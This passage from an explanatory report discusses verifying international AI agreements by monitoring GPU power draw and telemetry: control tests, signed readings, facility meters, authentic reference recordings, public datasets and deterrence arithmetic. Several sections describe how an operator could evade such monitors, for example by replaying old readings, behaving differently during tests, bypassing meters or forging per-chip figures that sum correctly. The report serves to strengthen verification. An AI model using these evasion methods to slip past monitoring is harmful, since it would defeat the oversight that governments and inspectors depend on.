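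The verifier could run controls of increasing difficulty and record their scores. Scores drifting towards the threshold would then warn the verifier before the detector misses anything. Running a five-minute control on every GPU each day would take about 0.35% of a site's computing time. Testing a random 1% of the GPUs each day would cut this to 0.0035%, but a fault on a single GPU could then go unnoticed for months.

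Kimpson also recommends testing with permitted workloads absent from the reference recordings, to see whether the detector raises false alarms.

Controls offer little protection against an operator who behaves differently during the test. The control runs on the operator's machine, so the operator may know when it starts. They could report genuine readings until it ends and then go back to replaying old ones.

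### Why the readings must be authentic

A detector's accuracy figure doesn't hold if the operator can change the readings. If the operator replaced the readings from a training run with a recording of inference, even a detector that classifies 98% of genuine windows correctly would flag that run only as often as it wrongly flags real inference.

Signed telemetry is one solution. Rahman and Tajdari set out three requirements:

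1. The monitor must read the chip's counters through a path that the operator can't alter.
2. The hardware must sign the readings with a secret key and include a fresh value from the verifier, so that the operator can't forge them or send old ones.
3. The system must check at startup that nobody has replaced the monitoring program or the classifier.

Together, these would show that the readings came from a particular chip at a particular time and that nobody changed them on the way. They would not correct an inaccurate sensor or reveal chips the operator never registered. Baker and colleagues warn that security features inside chips depend on suppliers a rival state may not trust, and that insecure chips might have to be replaced.

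An outside meter doesn't rely on the operator's software, but Gargiulo and Kulp expect that their current probe would need protection against tampering and probably continuous monitoring on site. The verifier also has to know what the meter doesn't measure. Kimpson's probe, for example, missed the current the GPU drew through its PCIe slot. At a facility, inspectors would need to look for power supplies that bypass the meter.

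Using both would allow a cross-check, because the power that all the chips report, plus cooling and other overhead, should rise and fall with the total at the meter. Replayed readings would probably not match the meter's timing. The simultaneous recordings from the first stage would show how large a mismatch is normal. The check covers only the total, so an operator might still forge individual readings that add up correctly.

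### Is the reference itself genuine?

A signature check also needs reference recordings free of training, much as nuclear inspectors need a genuine warhead, called a template, to compare others with. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could make an unannounced visit to a random launch site and pick a random warhead from a missile on active duty. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that confidence in the template comes from the circumstances in which it was obtained, since a state has good reason to keep real warheads on the missiles it relies on.

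The closest equivalent for AI would be an unannounced recording on a random server while it serves real customers. This would give weaker assurance, because a GPU can serve customers and train a model at the same time. The verifier would also need to control what runs during the recording, perhaps by supplying the software and disconnecting the server from machines that could take part in training. Kimpson made all the reference recordings honestly, so the experiments did not test such safeguards. The 2017 warhead paper also leaves the problem open, because solving it would require classified knowledge of how a country keeps track of its weapons.

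### Data and test beds in 2026

Researchers can already repeat or extend some of the experiments on single machines.

| Resource | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second current recordings from one H200, including 680 of disguised training | Decode and other GPUs |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200, with analysis code | Large models and other GPUs |
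| Rahman and Tajdari | A classifier and the code for their workloads | Runs across several servers and other makers' chips |
| Wang and colleagues | GPU power ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning and 405 serving runs | Disguised training, other makers' chips and runs across several servers |
| MIT Supercloud | Telemetry from real users' jobs on V100 GPUs | Recent chips and controlled comparisons |

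Wang and colleagues plan to release their complete dataset once their paper is accepted. Other researchers can also submit recordings on their website, and these are reviewed before publication, so the dataset could grow to cover more settings.

The main shared test bed is Side Channel Cloud, where the company Amodo Design offers GPUs fitted with measuring equipment for security research. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson both used an H200 there.

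None of these resources combines chip readings with facility meter readings from a multi-node run, and none covers TPU, Trainium or Ascend chips. According to Kimpson and colleagues, measurements of whole facilities exist but are proprietary. Data from one 64-node cluster with synchronised meters would fill the largest gap, but would cover only one site.

Public data also become less useful for testing over time. Arp and colleagues warn that researchers gradually learn the peculiarities of a well-known dataset and build them into new methods. Whoever makes the first cluster recordings should therefore keep some of them private for blind trials.

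### Deploy now or wait?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that telemetry monitoring is already viable if the hardware can guarantee authentic readings. They add that operators would find it harder to evade monitoring of chips, clusters and facilities at once than monitoring at any one of those levels. Heim and colleagues were more cautious in 2024. They thought cloud providers could probably develop ways to classify workloads from data they already held, but listed resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem.

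Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around both on-chip and outside monitoring until research advances substantially. They call for pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat the systems. In the meantime, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could provide some assurance with little new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly treats power, heat and network measurements as clues. According to the paper, reasonable assurance would probably require a combination of methods, such as tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms in the chips and on-site inspectors.

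Cankaya wants verification that could be installed within weeks or months, and so opposes relying on new technology that nobody has validated. Cankaya also wants tests to identify the typical false positives before deployment, and an agreed procedure for tracing each alarm to a technical error or deliberate cheating. These tests should start before there is a treaty. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists methods that will be effective later only if research on them begins early.

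An imperfect detector can still discourage cheating. Cankaya draws on a rule from cryptography: cheating doesn't pay when

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If the loss from being caught is five times the gain from a secret run, any chance of being caught above 20% is enough to deter it. But an alarm that nobody can explain may not count as being caught. If a detector flags 90% of secret runs and investigators can prove only a tenth of those cases, the chance of being caught is 9%. Better investigation might then deter more secret runs than a more accurate detector would.

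How long to wait before relying on a detector should depend on what people do with the results. A cloud provider could start now by running one in the background and comparing its flags with jobs whose purpose it already knows. No customer would suffer from a false alarm, and the provider would collect weeks of data from real workloads, which the published studies lack. Under a treaty, an early detector could give inspectors a reason to look more closely at a site. But until it has passed tests on whole clusters with authentic readings, they should not treat the absence of an alarm as a reason to cancel an inspection.
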